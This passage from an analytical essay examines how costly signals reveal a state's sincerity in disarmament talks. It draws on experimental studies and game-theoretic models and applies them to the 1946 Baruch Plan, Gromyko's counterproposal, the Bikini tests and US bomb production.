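Trial rounds thus separate benign states from hostile ones when their stakes are between two thirds and two times those of the main round. If the chance that the other state is benign falls to one in ten, the range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.25 times the main round's stakes. The states can still reassure each other, but they have to start small and have very little room for error.

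The experiment collected 8,046 observations from 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played the game for money at Purdue University. A computer paired the players at random and told each one their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The stakes in the trial ranged from a fifth of those in the main round to twice as much. After the trial, each player guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if correct, and stated how confident they were.

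The results went in the direction Kydd predicted. Benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals when the trial stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when they were highest. Players also gained more trust in a partner who had risked more. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the main round after a trial with medium stakes.

Benign pairs did not cooperate very often, however. Across all levels of trust taken together, their best cooperation rate was just over 40 percent. Even when trust was high from the start, the rate peaked at 54 percent, although Kydd's model predicts that nearly all such pairs should succeed. When trust was low, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time at middling stakes. Benign players defected in the trial round in 43 percent of the cases where cooperating had the higher expected payoff. In one high-trust condition,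 for example, they could expect 91 cents from cooperating and 65 cents from defecting. Players who defected against their own interest guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated.

Yoder and Haynes conclude that the signals work but that some people assume the worst anyway. They allow that experienced policymakers might reason better than students. Policymakers might also be more cautious because they have more to lose, whereas a student who trusts the wrong partner loses less than a dollar.

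Quek ran experiments to test how much a signal has to cost to be believed. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about two unnamed countries in a dispute over territory, one of which threatened war. Quek varied the kind of cost the threat carried and the size of that cost (0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale). Participants rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

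| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Participants gave a low-cost gesture no more credit than a free one, except when the country could recover the cost by keeping its word. Quek links this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. For installment costs, even the difference between no cost and high cost could have been due to chance. The four experiments were worded differently, so the rows are not directly comparable. All four also concerned threats, and a public that believes a country will fight for territory it has paid to claim may be harder to convince that a country will give up a weapon. Still, a government that closes one obsolete plant alongside a grand offer should probably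 not expect much credit for the closure.

### Who bears the cost

Laboratory players bear the losses from their own signals, while presidents and general secretaries can often pass the losses on to taxpayers or soldiers. Bowen argues that this explains why rival governments believe some costly signals and not others. In Bowen's account, these governments look for leaders who risk their own political position by acting against the interests of people they depend on, such as the army or the party elite.

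Bowen used archival records to test this on nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States. In Bowen's judgement, American policymakers read five correctly: the SALT I and SALT II strategic arms talks, the troop cuts of 1960 and 1988, and the Helsinki accords on European security. They misread the other four: a disarmament proposal of 10 May 1955, the troop cut of 1956, the treaty that ended the occupation of Austria, and a 1972 agreement on basic principles of relations between the two countries.

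The three troop cuts make the most useful comparison. The Soviet Union gave up soldiers each time, a textbook sunk cost, yet the Americans misjudged the 1956 cut and judged the other two correctly. The size of the country's sacrifice does not seem to be enough on its own for observers to judge an offer correctly. Bowen's explanation fits the Norland model if *c* is what the president personally stands to lose. The president may lose nothing from a shutdown that costs the treasury a fortune, but may lose office over one that enrages the generals.

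Nine cases from one rivalry are weak evidence, and Bowen chose them to test this theory against others. A historian also cannot say that the Americans read a signal correctly without knowing what Soviet leaders intended, which is disputed. Observers can still use the idea, because opposition at home is often visible. If Norland's defence minister resigns over an offer, that is better evidence of its sincerity than the price of the machines.

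### Reading signals through prior beliefs

All of this assumes that a receiver who sees a costly act recognizes it as costly. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, object that the cost of a signal depends partly on who is looking at it. They ran two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Reassuring signals had the most effect on people who needed reassurance least, and so drove opinions further apart.

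Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, which means accepting evidence that fits one's general outlook and finding fault with the rest. But some widening would occur even among people who reasoned perfectly. Suppose two observers of Norland's shutdown agree that the act is four times as likely from a sincere offerer as from an insincere one. If the first observer initially sees a 5 percent chance that Norland is sincere and the second sees a 60 percent chance, Bayes' rule raises their estimates to 17 and 86 percent. The gap between them grows from 55 points to 68, so a widening gap does not by itself prove that anyone is biased.

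The objection is stronger when receivers disagree about the ratio. A Sudmark general who is convinced that Norland lies will think that an insincere Norland would also have shut down its machines, perhaps because they were old, or to lull Sudmark before an attack. The general therefore considers the act as likely from a liar as from an honest state, and the estimate stays at 5 percent. The general is not making a logical error. Almost any sacrifice has both an innocent and a sinister explanation, and people who already distrust the offerer easily find the sinister one.

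But Sudmark can check some of the general's explanations. Its engineers can learn whether the machines were old, and its diplomats can learn whether Norland's own generals fought the closure. If observers write down which steps an insincere offerer would refuse to take before the signal arrives, they will find it harder to explain those steps away afterwards.

Norland also has to allow for the general. If it expects Sudmark to dismiss whatever it does, it will put the chance of acceptance at 10 percent rather than 30, and even a sincere Norland will then give up no more than 3 to send a signal. Giving up 4 would have shown Sudmark that the offer was sincere, but Norland no longer finds it worthwhile, and the general then points out that Norland has given up nothing.

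## The terms of the Baruch Plan: who gives up what, and when

A suspicious rival can read bad intent into any gesture, but has less room to do so with the terms of an offer, which are written down and available from the first day. Many people think the terms alone can show whether an offer is sincere, and Soviet officials read the Baruch Plan this way. According to the United Nations record, the Soviet delegate told the Security Council that the American proposals were one-sided and aimed to give one country a monopoly on atomic energy production. To judge that charge, we need to know what each side would have given up, and in what order.

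### Ownership instead of inspection

Lilienthal's consultants spent a little over seven weeks on the plan that Baruch later adapted. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), rejected the simplest scheme, in which countries promise not to make bombs and inspectors check that they comply.

The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants thought no system of inspection could give reasonable security against diversion. One of their examples was a reactor that makes plutonium while it produces heat and power. If a country may run the reactor but may not put the plutonium in a bomb, inspectors have to work out what the country means to do with the material. Uranium mines posed the same problem, since ore for a power station looks like ore for a weapon. The consultants' answer, quoted in Nuclear Policy 101's lecture notes *The Acheson-Lilienthal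 Report and the Baruch Plan*, was to let only an international authority mine uranium. Any other mine would then be a "red light", whatever its owner said it was for.

The consultants applied this reasoning to every activity they called dangerous: mining uranium, enriching it, separating plutonium, running reactors suited to making plutonium, and researching weapons. The authority would own or manage all of these. According to the chapter on the authority's functions in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, it would also survey the world for uranium and thorium and own or lease every useful deposit. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no state could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its soil. Countries could keep safe activities, such as running small research reactors.

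In modern terms, according to a later IAEA article, the planners of 1946 did not believe that a universal non-proliferation treaty would be a sufficient guarantee, even in a world without nuclear weapons.

### What Baruch added

In his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch kept the proposed international authority and listed five offences that states should punish: illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb, possessing or separating material for one, seizing the authority's plants, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. The treaty would fix the penalties in advance, and no state could veto them.

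Baruch justified this by the need for speed. Once the authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A debate in the Security Council could use up much of that time.

The consultants made a similar estimate of about a year, but they thought of their plan as an alarm. Wu retells a story that one of them used to explain it. The ruler of an imaginary Ruritania sends soldiers to throw out the authority's staff and seize its factory. While his scientists spend a year on a bomb, the other member countries go to war with Ruritania using ordinary weapons, without needing a Security Council vote, and their first target is the factory. When Baruch's team met the Acheson and Lilienthal groups, both groups unanimously opposed adding penalties, apparently because they thought the idea unworkable.

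Baruch also reduced the authority's control over industry. Zaidi and Dafoe write that his plan shifted mining and refining to private companies and let the authority own only what was potentially dangerous to world security. His speech was vaguer, putting uranium under the authority's "dominion" and leaving the form of control over each type of deposit to be settled later.

### The order of steps

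Neither the consultants nor Baruch wrote a timetable. Their texts, together with the letter in which Acheson's committee passed on the consultants' report, give roughly this order:

| Step | What the Soviet Union gives up | What the United States gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Talks in the UN commission | Nothing specified | Theoretical information that other members need to understand the plan |
| States ratify the treaty, and the authority starts on raw materials | Full information on its uranium and thorium, access for surveyors, then control of the deposits | The same for its own deposits, and most of its remaining scientific secrets |
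| The authority takes over production | Any plants it has built, and the right to build its own | The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the know-how to run them |
| The whole system is in effective operation, with penalties in force | Any weapons research | The Los Alamos laboratory, the design of the bomb and the bombs themselves |

If the plan had collapsed at the second step, the Americans would have known where the Soviet uranium was, and the Soviets would have learned some physics and more about American ore. The United States would still have had all its bombs, plants and bomb designers. In the section on the transition that Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reprints, the consultants assured American readers that if the effort failed, their country would "at all times be in a favorable position" in atomic weapons. The government had published the report, so Soviet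 officials could read the assurance too.

The Americans would still have given something early. Acheson's committee estimated that the first American disclosures might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five. The consultants also thought the authority might need to start keeping accounts at American production plants in its earliest days. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the Soviets would have revealed secrets at first without the United States reciprocating. That is true of weapons but too strong for the whole exchange.

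A more serious problem for the Soviet Union was that the last step, an end to American bomb production, had no date. Acheson's committee wrote that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some point, but declined to say whether at the outset or much later. Baruch offered to stop once an adequate system was working, "as we finally work it out". According to Wu, two follow-up memoranda from the American delegation did not settle the matter either.

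The consultants expected the American lead to change profoundly within five to twenty years even without a plan. If the authority had taken fifteen years to reach the last step of the transition, the United States might have given up little more than it would have lost anyway. The Soviet Union would have spent those years without a bomb and would have renounced one for good.

The commission's first report, of December 1946, gave the commission itself the power to decide when each step was complete. Ten of its twelve members had just voted for the American proposals. Such a majority might one day have decided that it was the Americans' turn to give something up, but it could not have made them comply, because only the United States would have atomic bombs until the last step.

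### Where the stages came from

Wu traces the idea of stages to Acheson's committee, and especially to Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Giving up the atomic monopoly in a single step would therefore leave the Soviets stronger. Acheson wanted each stage to show whether other countries were keeping their commitments before the next one began. The consultants had not planned to include stages, and they thought it bad tactics to put distrust of other nations into the plan, but they agreed to add a section because somebody else would write it if they refused.

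A government could have these reasons and still want the treaty. A country that fears a neighbour's army has good cause to disarm slowly, whether or not it hopes to finish disarming.

The Soviet Union had also accepted the principle of stages before Baruch spoke. At the Moscow conference of December 1945, the Americans wanted the UN commission to finish each stage of its work before starting the next, and the Soviets wanted the commission tied closely to the Security Council. According to Wu, each side largely got what it wanted by accepting the other's demand. Six months later, Baruch kept the stages but proposed to remove the veto, which had made the tie to the Security Council valuable to the Soviets. They must have seen this as reopening their half of the bargain.

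The strict sequence was a choice. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a State Department plan that allowed a new stage of control to begin before the previous one was complete. Byrnes accepted the plan and presented it in Moscow that same December.

### Gromyko's reverse order

Gromyko answered Baruch on 19 June 1946 with two papers. *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) proposed a complete ban on atomic weapons, and *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* dealt with the commission's work on control.

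The Soviet draft convention required states to destroy their atomic weapons within three months of its coming into force, and only the United States had any. Breaking the ban would be a crime against humanity, but each country would punish offenders under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply, would organize the exchange of atomic information and see that states observed the agreement.

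Gromyko had a reasonable argument for this order. In Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a July 1946 newspaper report, he asks why nations should stockpile atomic weapons if they all agreed to use atomic energy only for the benefit of mankind. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a short official history, the Soviets also argued that negotiations could not be fair while one side could use its monopoly to coerce the others.

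But his terms were as lopsided as Baruch's, in the other direction. Within three months the United States would have had to destroy its bombs, its main counterweight to the Soviet army, while the Soviet Union had none to destroy. The Soviet crash programme to build a bomb would have been illegal, but there would have been no working inspection system to detect it. Control would have had to wait for a later agreement, and Wu notes that the Soviets themselves recognized that nobody could guarantee one. The Carnegie Endowment writes that they asked Washington to disarm first "knowing that the Americans would refuse".

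The convention would not have made the Soviet Union very safe either. Taking a bomb apart leaves its uranium or plutonium, which is the hardest part to make. In a 1947 debate on a Soviet amendment, the American representative argued that the real issue was control of this material. The Soviet representative replied that control could not be discussed apart from destruction. The delegates could not even agree on what "destruction" meant. Under Gromyko's terms, the Americans could have destroyed every bomb and kept the material, plants and people to make new ones. If Soviet leaders had expected the convention to take effect, they would have had a strong reason to close this gap. They left it open, which fits the view of many historians that they wrote the convention for propaganda.

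### The joker argument

Critics of the Baruch Plan can call its veto clause a "joker", Nogee's term for a provision put in to draw a refusal. The term is associated with Spanier and Nogee (1962), *The Politics of Disarmament: A Study in Soviet-American Gamesmanship*.

1. The Soviet Union could not accept a plan that removed its veto over punishment.
2. The Americans knew this when they proposed it.
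3. A government that wants an agreement does not make demands that it knows the other side cannot accept.
4. So the Americans did not want an agreement.

The first premise is roughly true of the clause as Baruch wrote it. Gromyko said in July 1946 that it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the great powers. The Soviet position was somewhat flexible, though. In 1947 the Soviets proposed that the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases", and they were willing to allow periodic inspection of declared plants. They could apparently have accepted being outvoted on daily business, provided that the body could not send armies against them.

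The premise also causes trouble for the critics if Stalin would have refused any terms, because then every clause was unacceptable and we can't learn anything about the veto clause from Moscow's refusal. The introduction to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, concludes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

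The Americans had plenty of reason to expect trouble over the veto. They had bargained with the Soviets over the link to the Security Council only six months earlier, and generals and admirals Baruch consulted also warned about the veto. Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz doubted that penalties would be effective or acceptable, although Carl Spaatz, the air force commander, liked the idea. But Wu found that American planners said very little to each other about what the Soviet Union would accept and concentrated on designing a system that would work. They may have been negligent in not asking this, since the answer was easy to find, but that is different from setting a trap.

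The third premise is false as it stands. A bank that requires collateral knows that some applicants have none, but it will lend to anyone who does, and it requires collateral because it needs the protection. For the argument to work, the critics must show that the Americans could have dropped the clause without losing anything a sincere government would need.

Defenders of the plan can reply that a clause was needed to make control work, or that the US Senate would have demanded it before ratifying, since a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. These replies are much stronger for some clauses than for others.

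The technical reasons are strongest for the survey of uranium, even though it would have exposed the Soviet Union first. Without knowing where the ore was, the authority could not have told a legal mine from an illegal one. The consultants called control of raw materials "an essential prerequisite for all further progress", and Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that they genuinely believed in their plan. The survey is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, even though it also suited the American military.

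The replies also justify the principle of giving up bombs in stages. It is hard to imagine senators in 1946 voting to hand over the country's main weapon before anyone had tested the system replacing it. But the replies do not explain why the last stage had no date or conditions that an outsider could check.

The reasons for the clause removing the veto are weak. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the veto was probably worthless strategically, since the only real sanction against a violator was the threat of war. The American delegation partly admitted this in a memorandum on the legal questions. It noted that Article 51 of the UN Charter already lets states defend themselves against armed attack, and suggested defining "armed attack" to include some of the preparations for an atomic one. States acting in self-defence need no permission from the Security Council, so this definition would have achieved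 much of what Baruch wanted without changing the veto.

The record also does not show that the Senate insisted on the clause. According to Wu, Baruch made the demand and won President Truman's approval for it. Two days before the speech, Baruch briefed the Senate's atomic energy committee, whose members seemed to welcome the plan. Their approval shows that the clause did not hurt the plan in Washington, but it does not show that the plan needed the clause.

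A needless clause is only moderate evidence of a trap, because people add them for many reasons. Wu suggests that Baruch wanted to negotiate the abolition of all weapons and, when Byrnes refused, tried to make the atomic treaty as airtight as possible. Zaidi and Dafoe mention his wish to be seen as the plan's author instead of a "messenger boy" for someone else's. Either motive would have led Baruch to include the clause in an offer he fully meant.

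The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, took the clause as a mark of good faith. It wrote a week after the speech that the Americans had set an example, and that they were willing to give up their own rights to the new authority once they were assured that it would be free to act.

### When honest states refuse inspectors

The joker argument is often paired with the claim that a state that refuses inspection must have something to hide. Defenders of the Baruch Plan could use this claim to accuse Moscow of insincerity in turn. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) shows why the claim fails, using a model of two states that would both be better off with an arms agreement.

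In the model, one state might build weapons in secret and the other watches it. An attempt to arm costs the first state *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability *λ*. If the attempt does not succeed at once, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*, which rises as inspection gets more thorough. The agreement saves the two states *S* between them by sparing them an arms race or a war. Conflict is worth *W* to the first state if it has the new weapons, and it gets *V* if the agreement collapses without them. The states value the next period at *δ* times the present one. An agreement can stop secret cheating only if

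*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

The left side is the most that the cheating state can expect to lose when the other side discovers the cheating and withdraws the benefits of the agreement. The right side is what it can expect to gain by arming. Suppose that *δ* = 0.9, *λ* = 0.1, *k* = 0.1 and *S* = 1, and that the new weapons would improve the state's position by *W* − *V* = 5. Then *τ* must be at least 0.32, so inspectors must catch about a third of the attempts. If more decisive weapons would improve its position by 8, inspectors must catch about two thirds.

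Inspectors who visit a factory to look for one kind of weapon also see any other weapons there, the guards, the railway line and the state of the roof. At some level of inspection, the inspecting state learns so much that it would do better to attack or race ahead than to keep the agreement. The inspected state will not allow inspection beyond that level, even if it has no wish to cheat.

Suppose this ceiling is 0.5. In the first example, any detection rate between 0.32 and 0.5 works, so the states can agree. In the second, they need at least 0.65 but can tolerate at most 0.5, so they cannot agree. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They also prove that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to break it.

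The trade-off between inspection and secrecy was especially hard for the Soviet Union in 1946. The agreement was meant to leave no country with bombs, so even a few secret ones would have mattered a great deal, and inspection had to be very good. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. The Soviet state also kept far more secret than the American one, so surveyors looking for uranium would have learned far more than where the uranium was. Wu describes the fear that foreigners in positions of authority would find strengths to attack and weaknesses to exploit. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, was best placed to attack any targets they found.

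American scientists had themselves explained why this would be frightening. The wartime Jeffries Report, which Nuclear Policy 101 quotes, compared atomic powers to two men with machine guns in a room a hundred feet square, where the one who attacks first is sure to win.

Coe and Vaynman discuss a case that shows a refusal can be misleading, though they do not examine the Baruch Plan. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq kept obstructing UN inspectors, and American officials took this as proof that it was hiding banned weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them. Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect his palaces and bodyguards from the United States, which was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams.

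The consultants' plan partly eased the problem, because an inspector who only has to find out whether a plant exists needs to see less than one who has to judge what it is for. A neutral monitor also helps, since it can report whether a state is complying and keep whatever else it learns secret. Coe and Vaynman add that this works only if both sides trust the monitor. Under Baruch's proposal, the authority would recruit staff for proven competence and, "so far as possible", internationally. The Soviets expected to lose votes at the UN and had little reason to trust a staff that answered to the majority there.

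### Changing places

In a public speech in October 1946, Baruch asked why America alone should sacrifice by disarming. If the world needed "equality of sacrifice", he said, every country should take part. That is a fair standard for judging the American terms too.

Suppose the Soviet Union had been the only country with the bomb in 1946, most UN members had been its allies, and it had offered the United States the Baruch Plan. The United States would have had to let an authority controlled by Soviet allies survey its uranium, renounce any bomb of its own, and give up its veto over punishments that only the Soviet Union had the atomic weapons to carry out in full. In return, the Soviet Union would have disposed of its bombs once it and its allies agreed that the system was working.

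The public record suggests fairly clearly that the United States would not have accepted similar terms itself. It insisted on a veto when governments designed the Security Council in 1945. Wu quotes the explanation that the administration would not let anyone order American forces into an unknown future action without its consent, and that officials assumed Congress would never agree to this either. The United States also rejected Gromyko's convention because it would have had to disarm first and trust that control would follow, though Baruch was asking the Soviets to open up before the United States disarmed. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA report that recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though inspections were the only way to be sure of Soviet compliance.

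Whether the offerer would accept its own terms is a more useful question than whether the rival could. The rival's limits often have to be guessed, so an offerer can always claim to have misjudged them, but it can't so easily claim not to know its own. A government that has recently refused to give up its veto has excellent evidence of how another great power will react to the same demand. If control would work without that demand, a government that wants the treaty has every reason to leave it out.

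Asking who gives up what also shows whether terms that are equal on paper are equal in effect. Baruch's plan took the veto away from all five permanent members, as the Spectator noticed. But a country that expects to win the votes gives up far less with its veto than a country that expects to lose them.

Gromyko's convention does no better. If the Soviet Union had been the only country with atomic bombs, it would hardly have destroyed them within three months, relying on a promise to discuss inspection afterwards.

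An offer can fail this test without being a sham. In the early 1980s the United States proposed to ban intermediate-range missiles and let inspectors go anywhere at any time. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and other secrets. They still wanted an agreement, so they proposed inspections at a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The two governments signed a treaty in 1987.

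The American government could have made similar changes in 1946. It could have named a date, or a condition that outsiders could check, for ending bomb production. It could also have promised accounting at Oak Ridge and Hanford from the authority's first day, as the consultants had already suggested, and relied on the right of self-defence instead of attacking the veto. None of these changes would have required it to give up any existing bombs before the last stage.

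## What the United States did and said in private while its offer stood

Soviet officials could study the text of Baruch's proposal and watch how the United States behaved while the offer stood. In the seven weeks after the speech, American forces exploded two atomic bombs in the Pacific, and a new law barred the government from sharing its knowledge of the atomic industry with any foreign country. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford went on making material for more bombs. Historians can now also read what Americans wrote to one another about the plan, which Soviet officials could not see at the time.

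### The tests at Bikini

The tests grew out of a dispute between the American armed services. Soon after Japan surrendered, Army Air Forces leaders proposed sinking captured Japanese warships with atomic bombs. They believed air power had made navies outmoded. The admirals, worried about the navy's future, agreed because they wanted to measure how well ships would hold up.

President Truman approved the plan for the tests on 10 January 1946, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. That was two weeks before the UN set up its atomic commission and five months before Baruch spoke. By then the Joint Chiefs of Staff had also decided to invite the world's press, as the National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads* recounts. The government therefore did not devise the tests to go with its offer, but by the spring it knew that the two would coincide.

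Senator Scott Lucas objected to a "grandiose display of atomic power", and others warned that holding the first atomic test on 15 May would send the wrong message while Washington was discussing international control. Truman postponed the test to 1 July because of the UN talks, according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016).

The postponement arguably made the timing worse, although it looks like the restraint that a sincere offerer might show. The UN commission first met on 14 June. A test in mid-May would have come a month before the talks, but the first bomb went off seventeen days into them and the second on 25 July.

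Some people saw the Bikini tests as part of the American negotiating position. Makhijani, in *The Atom Bomb visits Bikini*, reads them as a demonstration of the punishments that Baruch had just proposed for states that broke the rules. Time reported in 1946 that the State Department sent the film of the second explosion to Moscow and to Paris, where diplomats were negotiating the peace treaties. A Belgrade newspaper accused Washington of updating Theodore Roosevelt's advice to speak softly and carry a big stick.

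The government had also invited two observers from each of the other countries on the UN commission. One of the Soviet observers, Simon Alexandrov, was in charge of obtaining uranium for the Soviet bomb project. He told an American scientist that the purpose of the tests was "to frighten the Soviets", and that they were not afraid. According to an American memorandum from the observers' ship, the two Soviets said that the Baruch Plan left the United States too powerful. When an American reminded them that the United States had promised to destroy all its bombs, they answered, "But we don't believe you." The memorandum's author is unknown and may have been gathering intelligence, but the objection matches what Soviet delegates were saying in public.

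The navy was also planning a third test for April 1947, but the Joint Chiefs postponed it indefinitely. Officials wanted to save the bomb and the effort for Los Alamos, which was designing a smaller and lighter weapon. The postponement was meant to help the United States arm faster, though an observer might have taken it as a gesture of goodwill because the talks were still going on.

### Production and the Atomic Energy Act

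The arsenal behind the offer was very small. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives these totals:

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Bombs built that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 |

The early arsenal may have been even smaller than these numbers indicate. An official history in the document collection of the advocacy group ICAAD estimates that in April 1947 the United States had parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

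Production was slow until 1948, the year the talks reached stalemate, when it rose more than tenfold. The low early figures do not show restraint. After the second Bikini test, the board that evaluated the results for the Joint Chiefs urged the government to keep producing atomic material for as long as anyone could use atomic bombs against the country. Zaidi and Dafoe find that both the American and the Soviet programmes continued unhindered during the negotiations.

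The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on 1 August, directed a new civilian commission to produce fissile material and required the president to decide at least once a year how much. It barred the commission from exchanging information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with foreign countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place.

The ban made no exception for Britain, America's wartime partner in building the bomb. The State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* lists proposals that British officials made to the Americans that spring, and a telegram from Prime Minister Clement Attlee to Truman. Since Congress shut out an ally as well as a rival, the ban is poor evidence of hostility to Moscow in particular and better evidence of a general reluctance to share. Legislators who refused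 this knowledge to the British might well have balked at giving it to the international staff that Baruch proposed.

But Congress also provided that an international agreement on atomic energy, once approved, would override any conflicting part of the Act. Truman had asked for something similar in February, when he told Senator Brien McMahon that the new commission should be able to carry out international agreements "at once". Wu thinks this section may have shown other countries that the United States was prepared for international control, while the secrecy provisions may have made them doubt that it would ever give up its monopoly. The override clause is the weaker signal, because Congress gave up nothing by passing it. No agreement could take effect without the approval of the Senate or of Congress as a whole.

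### Arming while offering to disarm

A suspicious observer could argue from these facts that the United States did not expect to give up its bombs. The observer would reason that a state expecting to give them up has no use for more, yet the United States built more, tested them in front of invited guests and kept the knowledge of how to make them secret.

The United States could have made its offer sincerely and still kept producing atomic bombs in case the talks failed. Someone selling a house keeps it insured until the buyer pays, and nobody takes that as a sign that the sale is a sham. American officials had a particular reason to want insurance, since the army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946. Continued production also broke no promise, because the published report on which Baruch based his plan had made clear that American atomic work would go on until the international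 authority existed.

James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of Acheson's committee, argued in a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations that the Russians were more likely to agree to effective control "if we keep our strength and continue to produce atomic bombs". The argument's weakness is that it would be just as convenient for an official who had no interest in an agreement.

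If building a bomb during disarmament talks proved bad faith, then both governments acted in bad faith, because the Soviet Union continued a bomb programme that its own draft convention would have outlawed. When Alexandrov landed in San Francisco after the tests, he told reporters that his country was preparing to set off an experimental bomb and would very likely invite UN members to watch.

Both sincere and insincere offerers hedge, so an observer can learn little from hedging alone. A more useful question is whether the offerer could have hedged less while giving up almost nothing, but chose not to.

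Suppose Norland has offered to give up its gene machines and is deciding whether to stop building new ones during the talks. Stopping raises the chance of an agreement by *d*, to *q*. An agreement is worth *B* to a sincere Norland. If the talks fail, the time lost costs it *L*. If they succeed, the lost time does not matter, because Norland gives up its machines anyway. A sincere Norland should therefore stop building if

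*dB* > (1 − *q*)*L*.

Let *B* be 10, and suppose that stopping would raise the chance of agreement from 5 to 10 percent. Stopping is then worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If a failure would leave Norland dangerously behind, with *L* at 2, the expected loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and even a sincere Norland keeps building. If Norland could quickly reverse a pause, so that *L* is only 0.3, the expected loss is 0.27, and a sincere Norland pauses.

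An insincere Norland gains nothing from a better chance of agreement, but it might pause to win praise, since it gives up so little by pausing. Such a pause is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, while refusing to pause can be much stronger evidence of insincerity. Suppose that 90 percent of sincere offerers and 60 percent of insincere ones would pause. If an observer initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Norland is sincere, a pause raises that estimate to 39 percent, and a refusal lowers it to about 10 percent.

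In 1946 the United States could have paused its atomic weapons work in at least two ways with little military risk. One was to postpone the Bikini tests until the UN commission reported at the end of December. The ships were already in place, the navy had moved the atoll's 167 inhabitants away in March, and keeping tens of thousands of people waiting would have been expensive. But the tests were mainly meant to show how warships would fare under atomic attack, and no other country had an atomic bomb, so the navy could have waited six months for the results.

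The government could also have kept its plants running but stopped turning their output into bombs. At the 1946 rate, a six-month halt would have meant three or four fewer bombs. Workers could have made up much of the loss later from the stored material, but three or four bombs was a large share of an arsenal of nine.

A halt in production would have been hard to use as a signal because output was secret. The Soviet Union would have had to take Washington's word for it or send people to count the material, and the count would have revealed how few bombs the United States could have made. A state that relies on an arsenal smaller than its rivals imagine may refuse to allow inspections for that reason alone. Canceling the tests would have been visible to everyone, so the decision to hold them in July is stronger evidence about the offer's sincerity than the decision to continue production.

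The calculation also depends on what officials believed a pause would achieve. According to the Department of Energy, Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, left a private talk with the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev in October 1946 convinced that stopping bomb production would do nothing to make the Russians accept inspection. In the example's terms, he put *d* at zero, and a sincere government that agreed with him would not have paused. But he reached this view after four months of deadlock, so it cannot explain why the government went ahead in July.

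### What American officials told one another

Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* cites this remark to explain why he could not accept Gromyko's proposal to destroy the bombs first.

Truman's remark is close to Baruch's public offer to dispose of the bombs once an adequate system was working, though it sounds damning. A president could have written it whether he planned to keep the bombs forever or to give them up at the last stage. The word "sure" might worry a rival, because neither Truman nor Baruch explained what would make him sure.

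On 24 May Baruch wrote to seven senior officers to ask how to control atomic energy and even how to outlaw war. Admiral Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, replied that the United States should not limit its bomb production until inspection had been tested and found effective and the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies. He thought that having the bomb would help in negotiating those treaties.

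Baruch's speech contained the first condition but not the second. Leahy's goal also differed from Baruch's. At about the time Baruch was preparing to offer to eliminate atomic bombs, Leahy, the president's chief of staff, was recommending a ban on their use except in retaliation approved by a majority of the Security Council, which assumes that somebody would still have them. Leahy had no power to set the terms, but if the Soviet Union had accepted, he would have been advising Truman when the time came to give up the bombs.

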